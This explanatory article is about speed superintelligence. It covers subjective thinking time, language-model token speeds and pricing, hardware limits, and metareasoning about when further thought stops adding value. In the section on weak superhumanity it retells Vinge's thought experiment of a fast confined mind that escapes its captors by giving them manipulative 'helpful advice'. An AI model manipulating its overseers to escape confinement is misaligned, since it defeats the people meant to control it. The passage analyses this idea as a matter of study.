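# Speed superintelligence and the strategic value of extra thinking time

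## What a speed superintelligence is

A speed superintelligence is an intellect that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes this definition. At a thousand times human speed, such a mind would do about 2.7 years of thinking each day. How much it would gain from that extra time matters most in a conflict or competition, where the other side acts while it thinks and where thinking can settle only some questions.

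Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a computer program that reproduces the workings of a human brain) running on fast hardware. The definition keeps ability at the human level and changes only the speed. A capable person could work out anything the fast mind does, given enough time and patience.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from two other kinds. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It can have thoughts that people cannot have in practice, much as people can have thoughts that other animals cannot.

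Bostrom's earlier work excluded collective superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) denied that a company or the scientific community counted as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This objection is about speed, since a large organisation can do a great deal of thinking and still take months to answer a question.

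The difference between many minds and one fast mind depends on whether the work can be split up. Thinking is serial when each step needs the result of the step before. In long division, nobody can find the third digit of the answer before the second, so a thousand helpers are no use. Thinking is parallel when people can split it up and work at the same time. A thousand people can proofread a page each in about the time one person takes to proofread one. Extra minds speed up only the proofreading, while a faster mind also speeds up the division.

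*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at any task the collective can do. The collective also loses time to communication between its members. In the post's example, a person at ten times normal speed would look up a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The post also offers a counterexample, which is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and habits of mind. Its answer is that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another, though this assumes the mind can break its own habits, which people find hard.

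*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that more computing power can speed up a machine's thinking in depth, through faster sequential computation, or in breadth, through parallel computation. Machines can do both. Genewein and colleagues expect machines to have an advantage over biological minds even under diminishing returns. Their threshold for superintelligence combines all the forms. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and also finish perhaps ten times sooner. A pure speed superintelligence is a much narrower concept, which makes it easier to reason about.

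Speed and quality are harder to separate. A commenter in the reading group observed that a faster mind finishes every task sooner by the same proportion, whereas a better method can suddenly make some tasks feasible. Another noted that extra speed sometimes produces quality, since an experimenter with time to run more trials makes fewer errors.

### Subjective and calendar time

Calendar time is time as it passes in the outside world, the same for everybody. Subjective time is the amount of thinking done, in units of what a human being would do in that time. If S is the speed-up factor, the number of times faster than a human a mind thinks, then

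subjective time = S × calendar time.

In a fable by Bostrom (2004), an enhanced dog called Albert tells a television interviewer that his training lasted a month for everyone else but over ten years for him. Albert's speedup factor S was therefore at least 120. Discussions of speed superintelligence usually consider higher factors, between a thousand and a million, because electronic components are millions of times faster than neurons.

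| Speed-up factor S | One calendar second | One calendar hour | One calendar day | A cup falling one metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 42 days | 2.7 years | 7.5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.1 years | 27 years | 75 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 114 years | about 2,740 years | 5.2 days |

Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book in which a person thinking at 10,000 times normal speed watches a friend drop a teacup. The cup sinks towards the carpet over "several hours" as the friend's face slowly takes on a look of dismay. Meanwhile the watcher orders a replacement, reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so at that speed the fall would seem to last about an hour and a quarter rather than several hours.

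Bostrom's other figures are more accurate. He says the same mind, running 10,000 times faster than a human brain, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, three seconds is equivalent to about eight hours of human thinking, and a four-hour afternoon to about four and a half years. At a million times human speed, he says, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, and eight hours would be equivalent to about 900 years.

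These figures all measure amounts of thought. The watcher has 75 minutes to consider the teacup but can catch it only if a hand is already close enough to reach it in half a second. A commenter in the reading group made the same point about agriculture, noting that a farmer who thinks ten times faster still gets only one summer a year.

### Weak superhumanity and the fast dog

The idea is older than Bostrom's book. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed it in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The essay was about what he called the Singularity, the point at which minds greater than human ones begin to drive progress. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical even if the machine was merely fast. He asked the reader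 to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, where the captors think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, four years for the prisoner is about two minutes for the captors.

Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and thought it a poor guide to the future. He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. That guess seems fair, since three weeks at a speedup of a million is more than 57,000 subjective years. His deeper objection was that strong superhumanity requires more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He clearly expected that it would not, though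 he allowed that the result might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

Four years later Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, put much the same question to a mailing list, without naming Vinge, and gave a mischievous answer. His answer relies on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a short table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and anyone of normal intelligence can act as one, given enough paper and patience. Bostrom assumed that a Turing machine can compute whatever a brain or any finite superintelligence does. So a sufficiently fast person with the right program could produce everything a superintelligence could.

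Dogs could also do the computing. Bostrom imagines a trainer teaching twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, so that each push carries out one step of a program. Their owner then copies the poodles' brains into an enormous computer, where they run back and forth along a virtual tape. Since any one dog will get bored and make mistakes, the majority decides each step, and dissenters receive a virtual electric shock. The program might simulate the brain of a human genius.

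In principle the reply works. A universal computer only needs parts that follow a few rules reliably, and voting among unreliable parts can supply that reliability. But others on the list pointed out the weakness within a day. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, objected that Bostrom had assumed the superintelligent program already existed, when writing it is the hard part. Anyone who had the program would do better to run it on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky (1997) added that the intelligence belongs to the program, whoever carries out the steps. Sandberg (1997) held that speed raises only the number of problems a mind solves in a given period, and that an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

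The method is also impractically slow. Suppose a person sped up a million times carries out one step per subjective second, or a million steps per calendar second. Bostrom's estimates at the time put the brain's capacity at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Even on the generous assumption that each step completes a whole operation, this person would need more than three calendar years to imitate one second of a genius's thought on the low estimate, and about 3,000 years on the high one.

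Finney asked whether a person a million times faster would be a superintelligence by "applying his own native reasoning powers", and doubted it. In an earlier debate he had argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long he thought, and had proposed testing this by giving an ordinary man some hard Mensa problems and unlimited time. Bostrom (1997) replied that only the whole system, and none of the dogs, would be superintelligent. He set aside the problem of sensory contact with so slow a world, which would probably drive the fast person mad, and said that this person would still be a superintelligence if somebody had taught him a universal intelligence algorithm. With that condition, Bostrom concedes most of the argument. A commenter in the reading group later illustrated the problem with a monkey that has a universal computer and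 knows it wants bananas, but may have no idea how to make the machine get them.

By the following summer Bostrom had moved closer to Vinge's view. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human brain, though he suspected that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut. There is good reason to suspect this in the human case, because people, unlike dogs, write things down, invent notations and build tools that do mental work for them, so a fast human mind could spend subjective centuries designing a better one. In his 2014 book, Bostrom allows that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others.

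How much the dog objection matters depends on the task. Speed may be worthless for finding an idea beyond any human mind. In a contest against people, though, the fast mind only needs to do better than they do in the time they have, and a person often does better on a problem with a year than with an hour. Vinge granted in the mailing-list discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that minds that merely ran faster "would not become much greater within themselves", but that to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist.

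### Four uses for the extra time

A mind with extra time in a conflict could use it to search further ahead, rehearse, prepare for contingencies, or react first. Vinge's essay already describes a version of searching and rehearsing. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests changes in the real world, while people run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still.

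Searching further ahead means considering longer sequences of moves and replies before choosing. This improves the result until saturation, the point beyond which more thinking adds little or nothing. A patient adult reaches saturation at noughts and crosses in an afternoon. Once a player knows the best reply in every position, another thousand years of study will win no more games. War and politics are obviously further from saturation, but it is hard to say how much further by reasoning alone.

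Rehearsing means going through a chosen plan repeatedly to find where it could fail. Many of these problems are what the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the small failures and delays that make simple actions hard in war. For example, a lorry will not start, an order reaches the wrong unit, or a bridge is too narrow for the guns. A planner who thinks of the bridge in advance can send someone to measure it, but cannot fix the problem by thinking alone.

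Preparing for contingencies means working out responses to events that may never happen. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the American retailer Target. When somebody steals chewing gum from one of its shops, the employee who steps in is no quicker than anyone else. The organisation did its thinking months or years earlier, when it designed the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Such plans also help with the fog of war, another idea that goes back to Clausewitz, which is uncertainty about the enemy, the terrain and one's own forces. A commander who cannot tell whether a wood hides a platoon or a division may think about it for a subjective decade and still not know, but he can prepare a plan for each case and send a scout.

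Reacting first takes the least thought. If two traders read the same announcement, the one whose order arrives first gets the old price. A mind with S = 1,000 that needs three subjective seconds to understand the news and decide has its order ready in three milliseconds, although the order travels to the exchange no faster than anyone else's.

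## How fast machine thinking can run

The usual argument for very large speed-up factors is that computer components run much faster than neurons. In his 2014 book, Bostrom put the peak firing rate of a biological neuron at about 200 times a second and the speed of a modern microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. If thinking sped up in the same proportion, S would be in the millions.

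In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Ege Erdil called this comparison misleading. A processor's clock is a regular electrical pulse. On the graphics chips (GPUs) that run most AI models, it ticks about a billion times a second, but nothing useful finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading a number from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks. The chip mainly does matrix multiplication, which combines a grid of stored numbers with a list of inputs. Even the smallest multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

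A language model does many of these multiplications in sequence. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications each, so one pass through the model takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds. Each pass produces one token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so the model writes 50 tokens per second. Erdil described this as not far from human reading speed, but 50 tokens is about 37 words, and most people read about four words per second. The model is therefore about nine times as fast as a human reader, which is still far below a factor of ten million.

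The comparison is just as doubtful on the brain's side. One commenter pointed out that a single firing of a neuron, like a clock tick, is not a unit of useful thought. Another, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated how many steps a brain can take in sequence. A person reacts to an event in about 300 milliseconds, and signals spend more than 100 of those travelling along the nerves to and from the brain. If synapses work through about 1,000 steps a second, the remaining time allows fewer than 200 steps. Erdil's language model has about the same depth and finishes in 20 milliseconds, so by this crude count it is roughly ten times as fast as a brain.

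### How a language model produces a token

The model first turns the text so far into lists of numbers. At each layer, the chip fetches the weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory, multiplies the lists by them and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Since each token depends on the ones before it, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the model, one after another.

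Arithmetic accounts for little of the delay. Erdil estimated that one token takes between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If arithmetic were the only limit, a single chip could therefore generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

Most of the time a model takes to write a reply is spent moving numbers. On a GPU, the weights sit in separate memory chips and must be moved to the processor for every token. Cerebras (2026), which sells an alternative to GPUs, calls this the memory wall. Spreading the model over more GPUs shortens this step, because each chip reads only its own share of the weights. But the chips must then exchange results at the end of every layer before any of them can continue. Each extra chip slows the exchange and saves less work than the last, so beyond some point adding chips makes the reply slower. Cerebras has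 a commercial reason to stress the faults of GPUs, but the same problem arises in any machine that splits each layer across separate chips.

The Cerebras processor is an entire silicon wafer, the disc from which other manufacturers cut many chips. It has 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 cores and can move 21 petabytes a second, enough to read all that memory in about two microseconds. An H100, which moves about 3.35 terabytes a second, would need about 13 milliseconds to read the same amount. A large model takes up several wafers, but each holds complete layers, so only the short lists of numbers passed between layers have to move from one wafer to another.

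The time it takes to fetch weights also explains why a fast reply costs more per token. Once the weights reach the processor, it can apply them to many users' text at once. If each fetch takes 20 milliseconds, one user gets 50 tokens per second. A hundred users sharing the same fetches also get about 50 each, so the hardware produces 5,000 tokens per second for little more than the cost of producing 50. To serve one customer faster, the provider has to use smaller batches and spread the weights over more chips, which then stand idle much of the time. By Erdil's figures, at 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the model would write more than 1,000 tokens per second but waste nearly all of the chip's capacity.

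### Speeds and prices in late 2026

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measured OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second, close to Erdil's estimate from two years earlier. OpenAI also sells a fast service for the same model. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 tokens per second for that service, measured on live traffic that Vercel, a cloud company, passes on to AI providers. The fast service costs twice as much for about 1.6 times the speed.

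Anthropic offers a similar service. According to its *Fast mode*, the service runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, though the wait for the first token does not shrink in the same way. In this mode, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs $16 and $80. The premium was higher when the mode launched on Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that it then cost up to six times the standard rate and $150 per million output tokens.

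The fastest frontier service is OpenAI's Ultrafast mode. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that it would run GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras says the weights and numerical precision are unchanged. If Sol also needs about 200 multiplications per token, each must finish in under seven microseconds.

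Whole tasks speed up by less than the writing does. In Cerebras' own tests, Sol in Ultrafast mode finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times faster than at standard speed, and hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. If the writing really ran 14 times faster, about a ninth of the original time on the professional tasks went to other work, such as running tools, so even instant writing would have made those tasks less than nine times faster.

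OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the price of faster service for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. The background services are for customers who can wait hours for a result.

| Service for GPT-6.2 Astra | Price per million output tokens | Multiple of standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
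| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

From March, a customer in a hurry will pay ten times as much for the same million tokens as one who can wait until the end of the working day.

### From tokens to subjective time

English speakers talk at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 75 words a second, 30 times the pace of speech. GPT-6 Astra, at 54 tokens per second, writes at about 16 times the pace of speech, and Sol, at 750 tokens per second, writes at about 225 times.

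It is tempting to read these numbers as values of S, but they only measure output. A model may need far more words than a person to solve the same problem, or far fewer. A better estimate compares the time each takes to reach an equally good answer:

S = human time ÷ (tokens needed ÷ tokens per second).

Suppose a problem takes a person an hour, and a model writes 100 tokens per second. If the model needs 20,000 tokens to solve it, it finishes in 200 seconds and the speedup S is 18. If it needs 200,000 tokens, it takes more than half an hour and S is 1.8. A mathematician may see at a glance that an approach will fail, while the model writes ten pages to find out. But the model may need only one draft for a summary that a person would draft three times.

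S can even be less than 1. Erdil gives the example of chess in 1997, when programs on home computers could match the best humans only if they had vastly more time to think. And if a machine cannot solve a problem at all, the comparison has no meaning. One commenter on the post therefore suggested measuring speed on the harder of the tasks that both people and machines can do, and judged that language models were already 10 to 100 times faster there. Erdil accepted that machines can be faster than people at particular tasks, but objected to treating this as a general speed of thought, because by the same logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

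Programming illustrates his objection. Another commenter calculated that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what an average developer writes. But the commenter conceded that models of the time could write little beyond routine code, so most of those lines would have saved a developer much less work than one would expect from the line count.

### Speed against quality

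The fast services run the same model and charge more for it. To go faster still, providers turn to smaller models, which have fewer weights to fetch and often fewer layers. OpenAI's *Speed* describes one of these, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, as a "fast, less-capable" programming model. The software developer Simon Willison reported OpenAI's claim that Spark writes 1,000 tokens per second. He compared it with the regular GPT-5.3-Codex by having both draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The regular model was significantly slower, but he thought its drawing was a lot better. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reported about 3,000 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120B, a model with 120 billion weights. That is four times the speed at which Cerebras later ran Sol.

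Smaller models are not always faster in practice. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 70 for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. Presumably OpenAI gives Sol more hardware.

Longer reasoning also delays a model's answer, because the model writes more first at much the same rate. At 54 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take 37 seconds and 50,000 take more than 15 minutes. Models often answer more accurately after reasoning for longer, so a user facing a deadline has to choose between a larger model and a smaller one that reasons at greater length. In ten seconds, GPT-6 Astra writes 540 tokens, Sol in Ultrafast mode up to 7,500, and gpt-oss-120B about 30,000.

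### The cost of a fast brain emulation

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a future economy of brain emulations. He argued that the cost of running an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. Billions of neurons in a brain work in parallel, so an emulation could run on many processors at once. Doubling its speed would mean using about twice as much hardware for half as long to do the same amount of thinking. A subjective year of thought would therefore cost about the same at any speed in this range. Above this range, the work could not be divided further, and each subjective year would cost more.

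At today's prices, language models do not follow Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed. If they did, a token would cost the same at every speed, because a token is a fixed amount of thinking. OpenAI charges three times as much per token for Ultrafast, and will soon charge six times as much. From March, a customer who keeps GPT-6.2 Astra writing all day will pay 84 times the standard bill if Ultrafast speeds it up by as much as it did Sol. Under Hanson's rule, the customer would pay 14 times the standard bill. OpenAI may be making more profit on customers in a hurry, but the need to fetch weights and exchange results is a real reason for fast tokens to cost more. Hanson's estimate assumes hardware that avoids these delays, and nobody has an emulation of a human brain to test it on.

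### Physical limits

Anders Sandberg examined the physical limits of computing in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999). One limit is that no signal can travel faster than light, so the parts of a larger computer must wait longer for results from one another. A mind that thinks faster must therefore be smaller if its parts are to stay synchronized.

The faster a machine mind runs, the smaller its hardware must be, because signals cannot travel faster than light. At 120 metres per second, Bostrom's figure for the fastest nerve fibres, a signal takes about 1.25 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. For a mind running S times faster, the crossing must take 1.25 milliseconds ÷ S. Light travels 375 kilometres in 1.25 milliseconds, so the machine can be at most roughly 375 kilometres ÷ S across. That is 375 metres at S = 1,000, enough for a large data centre,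 and about 37.5 centimetres at S = 1,000,000.

Fitting a mind into such a small space creates a heat problem. Erdil put the brain's computing capacity at about that of one H100, which draws 700 watts. This estimate is disputed because nobody knows how many of the brain's operations a machine would have to copy. If it holds, S = 1,000 needs 700 kilowatts, a modest load for a data centre. S = 1,000,000 needs 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station, inside a ball 37 centimetres wide. Each cubic centimetre would give off about 25 times as much heat as one commenter estimated for the same volume of a desktop processor.

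Better hardware could use far less energy per operation. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, and an H100 uses more than 200 million times that for each operation. So a million-fold speed-up may be physically possible, but only with machines very unlike today's.

The engineer who commented on Erdil's post thought that chips made with 2024 technology could already come close. His design gives every weight its own multiplier, so no weights have to be fetched. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and he expected it to run at about a million times the speed of a brain. Erdil replied that a far larger version, with 10^15 multipliers instead of 175 billion, would cover about two square kilometres. The speed of light would then limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second, only 300 times the engineer's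 figure for the brain. The engineer proposed dividing the machine into some 10,000 chips, each with its own clock, and joining them with optical links. Erdil pointed out that although this lets the clocks run faster, signals between chips still take just as long. The engineer also doubted that anyone would pay for such a machine, since slower hardware shared among many users earns more, and cameras and motors could not keep up with it.

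### Which speed-up factors have support

The table shows the engineering requirements for several values of S if the model thinks in as many words as a person would speak and needs 200 sequential multiplications per token. The last column uses the brain-crossing calculation above.

| S | Tokens per second | Time for each multiplication | Greatest width of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 150 microseconds | 37 kilometres |
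| 100 | 330 | 15 microseconds | 3.7 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 1.5 microseconds | 375 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 1.5 nanoseconds | 37 centimetres |

Good evidence supports values of S between 10 and 100 for tasks that language models can do as well as people and in about as many words. Ordinary commercial services already generate text fast enough for the lower end of this range, and Sol in Ultrafast mode exceeds the upper end. S can be far lower on problems where the model has to reason at much greater length than a person.

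A speedup of S = 1,000 is a reasonable projection. Gpt-oss-120B already comes close to the required number of tokens per second, but it is a small model and cannot do everything a human mind can. A model with the full range of human abilities would have to run at the same speed. The laws of physics allow this, and hardware that keeps weights beside the processor has already removed one large source of delay.

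At S = 1,000,000, each multiplication would have to finish in about one and a half clock cycles of a present-day GPU. No existing system comes within a factor of 1,000 of that speed, and the arguments that one could are about hardware nobody has built. S = 10,000, the factor in Bostrom's teacup example, is also conjecture, because a machine with the full range of human abilities would have to produce output about ten times as fast as the fastest of these small models.

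## When more thinking stops paying

At S = 1,000, a mind that has until tomorrow to decide could spend 2.7 subjective years on the decision. It should often stop much sooner, because each further day of thought eventually adds less value than the delay takes away. Rational metareasoning is the theory of choosing which thoughts are worth having.

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, as Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman recount in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989). In 1952 Good distinguished Type I rationality, which follows decision theory regardless of the time and effort reasoning takes, from Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. In 1968 he proposed using Type II rationality to control a chess program's search. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, credit Matheson with a similar insight the same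 year. Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a formal theory and tested it on the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

### The value of a computation

A computation here is any piece of thinking, such as checking a sum or following one line of play. Its value is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the thinking. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write this as

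VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a′ | b′) − max U(a | b)] − cost(c).

Here b stands for the thinker's present beliefs and b′ for the beliefs after computation c. U(a | b) is the expected worth of action a given beliefs b, and "max" selects the action with the highest expected worth. E is the average over the computation's possible results. The thinker therefore carries out the computation with the highest value, and when no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

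Suppose a commander can send his guns by a road, which is worth 60 points, or over a bridge, which is worth 90 if it can carry them and 10 if it cannot. He thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the bridge is worth 50 on average, and if he had to act now he would take the road. But he has the bridge's measurements, and with an hour of arithmetic he could work out whether it will hold. Half the time he would take the bridge and get 90, and otherwise he would take the road and get 60. That averages 75, which is 15 points more than he would get by acting now.

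If an hour's delay loses him 5 points, the arithmetic has a value of 10 and he should do it. If the delay loses him 20 points, the arithmetic has a value of −5 and he should set off at once. A commander with S = 1,000 would finish the arithmetic in 3.6 seconds and lose 0.02 points even at the higher rate, so its value would be almost 15, and no speed could raise it above 15.

In every decision, thinking can gain at most the difference in value between the option the thinker would choose now and the best one available. Nobody knows the size of this gap beforehand, so theorists work with its expected size. Horvitz and colleagues call this the expected value of perfect computation, which is the expected value of having the finished answer instantly. If two roads differ by at most one point, comparing them for a thousand years gains at most one point. Thinking of a third road can gain more, because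 it adds an option. Even a finished answer depends on the information that went into it, and some facts cannot be discovered by thinking.

Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and the doctors wait, she may have a cardiac arrest. If her lungs are not failing and the doctors put her on a ventilator, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from something like pneumonia. The doctors should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30% and a program's current estimate is 80%. If more computing could only move the estimate to between 75% and 85%, it has no value, however little time it takes. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of work by Russell and Wefald, says to skip a computation if it takes more time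 than it is worth or cannot make a difference.

The gap also limits how long it makes sense to think. Hay and colleagues proved that if every computation reduces the payoff by the same amount, the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the expected gap divided by that amount. At 20 points an hour, the commander's best policy therefore averages no more than 45 minutes of thinking. Individual cases can take longer. In their example, a program runs simulations to compare an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. Whenever successes and failures cancel out, the evidence is no stronger than it was at the start, so the program should continue. A rare run of such ties can therefore use up more points than the decision was worth, even though continuing was right at every step.

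### Anytime algorithms

A thinker who may have to stop at any moment needs an answer ready to act on. An anytime algorithm always has a usable answer and improves it for as long as it runs. For example, a delivery route planner can start with the addresses in the order they arrived, then swap pairs of stops whenever that shortens the route. If the dispatcher interrupts it, the driver takes the best route so far. Many chess programs work similarly, searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeping the best move found.

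Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed these methods for problems where finding the best answer is impossible or not worth the computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, wrote that such a method should return something useful for any amount of time, improve steadily without large jumps, and eventually converge on the ideal answer. An early deadline then lowers the answer's quality only slightly, whereas a proof missing its last step may be worthless.

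### A worked example

Suppose a plan is worth 100(1 − e^(−kt)) points after t days of thought, and each day of delay subtracts 10 points. This is a version of a model that Horvitz and Breese analysed. Thinking brings the plan's value closer to 100 but never all the way there, and a larger k makes it rise faster. For a human planner, let k = 1. The first day of thought then adds 63 points, the second 23 and the third 9. For a mind S times faster, k = S.

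The planner should stop when another moment of thought gains exactly what it costs. That happens when 100k × e^(−kt) = 10, which gives

t = ln(10k) ÷ k.

| S | Best stopping time | Subjective time used | Value of the plan | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 days | 2.3 days | 90 | 23 | 67 |
| 10 | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 99 | 4.6 | 94.4 |
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 6.9 days | 99.9 | 0.7 | 99.2 |
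| 1,000 | 13 minutes | 9.2 days | 99.99 | 0.09 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 seconds | 16 days | almost 100 | 0.0002 | almost 100 |

The first tenfold speed-up accounts for 27 of the 33 points that speed can add. Increasing the speed-up from a thousandfold to a millionfold adds about 0.1 points. At S = 1,000, the mind uses only 9.2 of the 1,000 subjective days it gets each calendar day.

The value of speed depends mainly on how harmful delay is. If each day of delay subtracts 1 point, the human planner already gets a net value of 94, and a thousandfold speed-up adds less than 6. If each day subtracts 100 points, the human planner should act at once with a worthless plan, while the fast mind still gets 99. Horvitz and Breese found the same sensitivity in their figures. On a scale where a finished answer is worth 1, doubling the penalty for delay from 0.04 to 0.08 per second cut the ideal thinking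 time from 9.2 seconds to 2.2 and the net value from 0.23 to 0.02.

The harm from delay is rarely the same every day. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Thinking only uses some power until the storm arrives, but then the rover may be damaged. If the storm is an hour away, a mind with S = 1,000 has 42 subjective days to plan before it arrives.

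### Slow, logarithmic and threshold returns

The small gain from a further thousandfold speedup depends on how quickly the plan's value approaches its ceiling. Horvitz and Breese also studied a slower curve, in which the shortfall shrinks in proportion to a power of the time spent. Suppose the plan is worth 100(1 − 1/d) after d subjective days, for d of at least 1, so halving the shortfall always takes twice as much thought. At S = 1,000 the best plan now takes 100 subjective days, and at S = 1,000,000 it takes 8.7 subjective years. The second thousandfold speedup still adds only about 2 points, because the plan's value is still capped at 100.

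Value may also grow with the logarithm of thinking time, so that every tenfold increase in thought adds the same amount. Suppose that amount is 10 points and each day of delay still subtracts 10 points. The best stopping time is then 10.4 hours at any speed, because fast and slow minds increase their total thinking by the same percentage in any given hour. At S = 1,000 the mind thinks for 434 subjective days, and at S = 1,000,000 for nearly 1,200 subjective years. Each thousandfold speed-up adds 30 points.

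Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If it might take a day, a month or a decade, each doubling of effort has roughly the same chance of solving it. Cotton-Barratt used similar reasoning to argue that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows with the logarithm of the resources. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a baseline of a 10% chance of a solution per doubling. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach an expected 10%. These arguments are about resources in general, including money and staff, and thinking time may be worth less without the others. The chance of a solution also can't keep rising by the same amount with every doubling, since it cannot exceed 100%.

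There is some evidence for this in computing. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power (2022)* attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to greater computing power, including the new algorithms needed to use it. Since 1990, computing power in these fields has grown by 38% to 145% a year, so a thousandfold increase takes 8 to 21 years. If speed were as useful as the computing power these fields added, S = 1,000 would help about as much as a decade or two of that growth. But some of that growth was in parallel computing, which does not speed up serial thinking.

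A third possibility is that a plan is worthless until the planner has a particular insight, and worth 100 points afterwards. If delay loses 10 points a day, a human planner who knows how long the insight will take should wait for it only if it will come within 10 days. For a planner at S = 1,000, those 10 days contain about 27 subjective years. The table compares net values for all these cases.

| How value grows | S = 1 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
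|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly towards a ceiling | 67 | 99.9 | almost 100 |
| Slowly towards a ceiling | 37 | 98 | 99.9 |
| With the logarithm of thinking | baseline | baseline + 30 | baseline + 60 |
| Insight after 20 subjective days | 0 | 99.8 | almost 100 |
| Insight after 50 subjective years | 0 | 0 | 99.8 |

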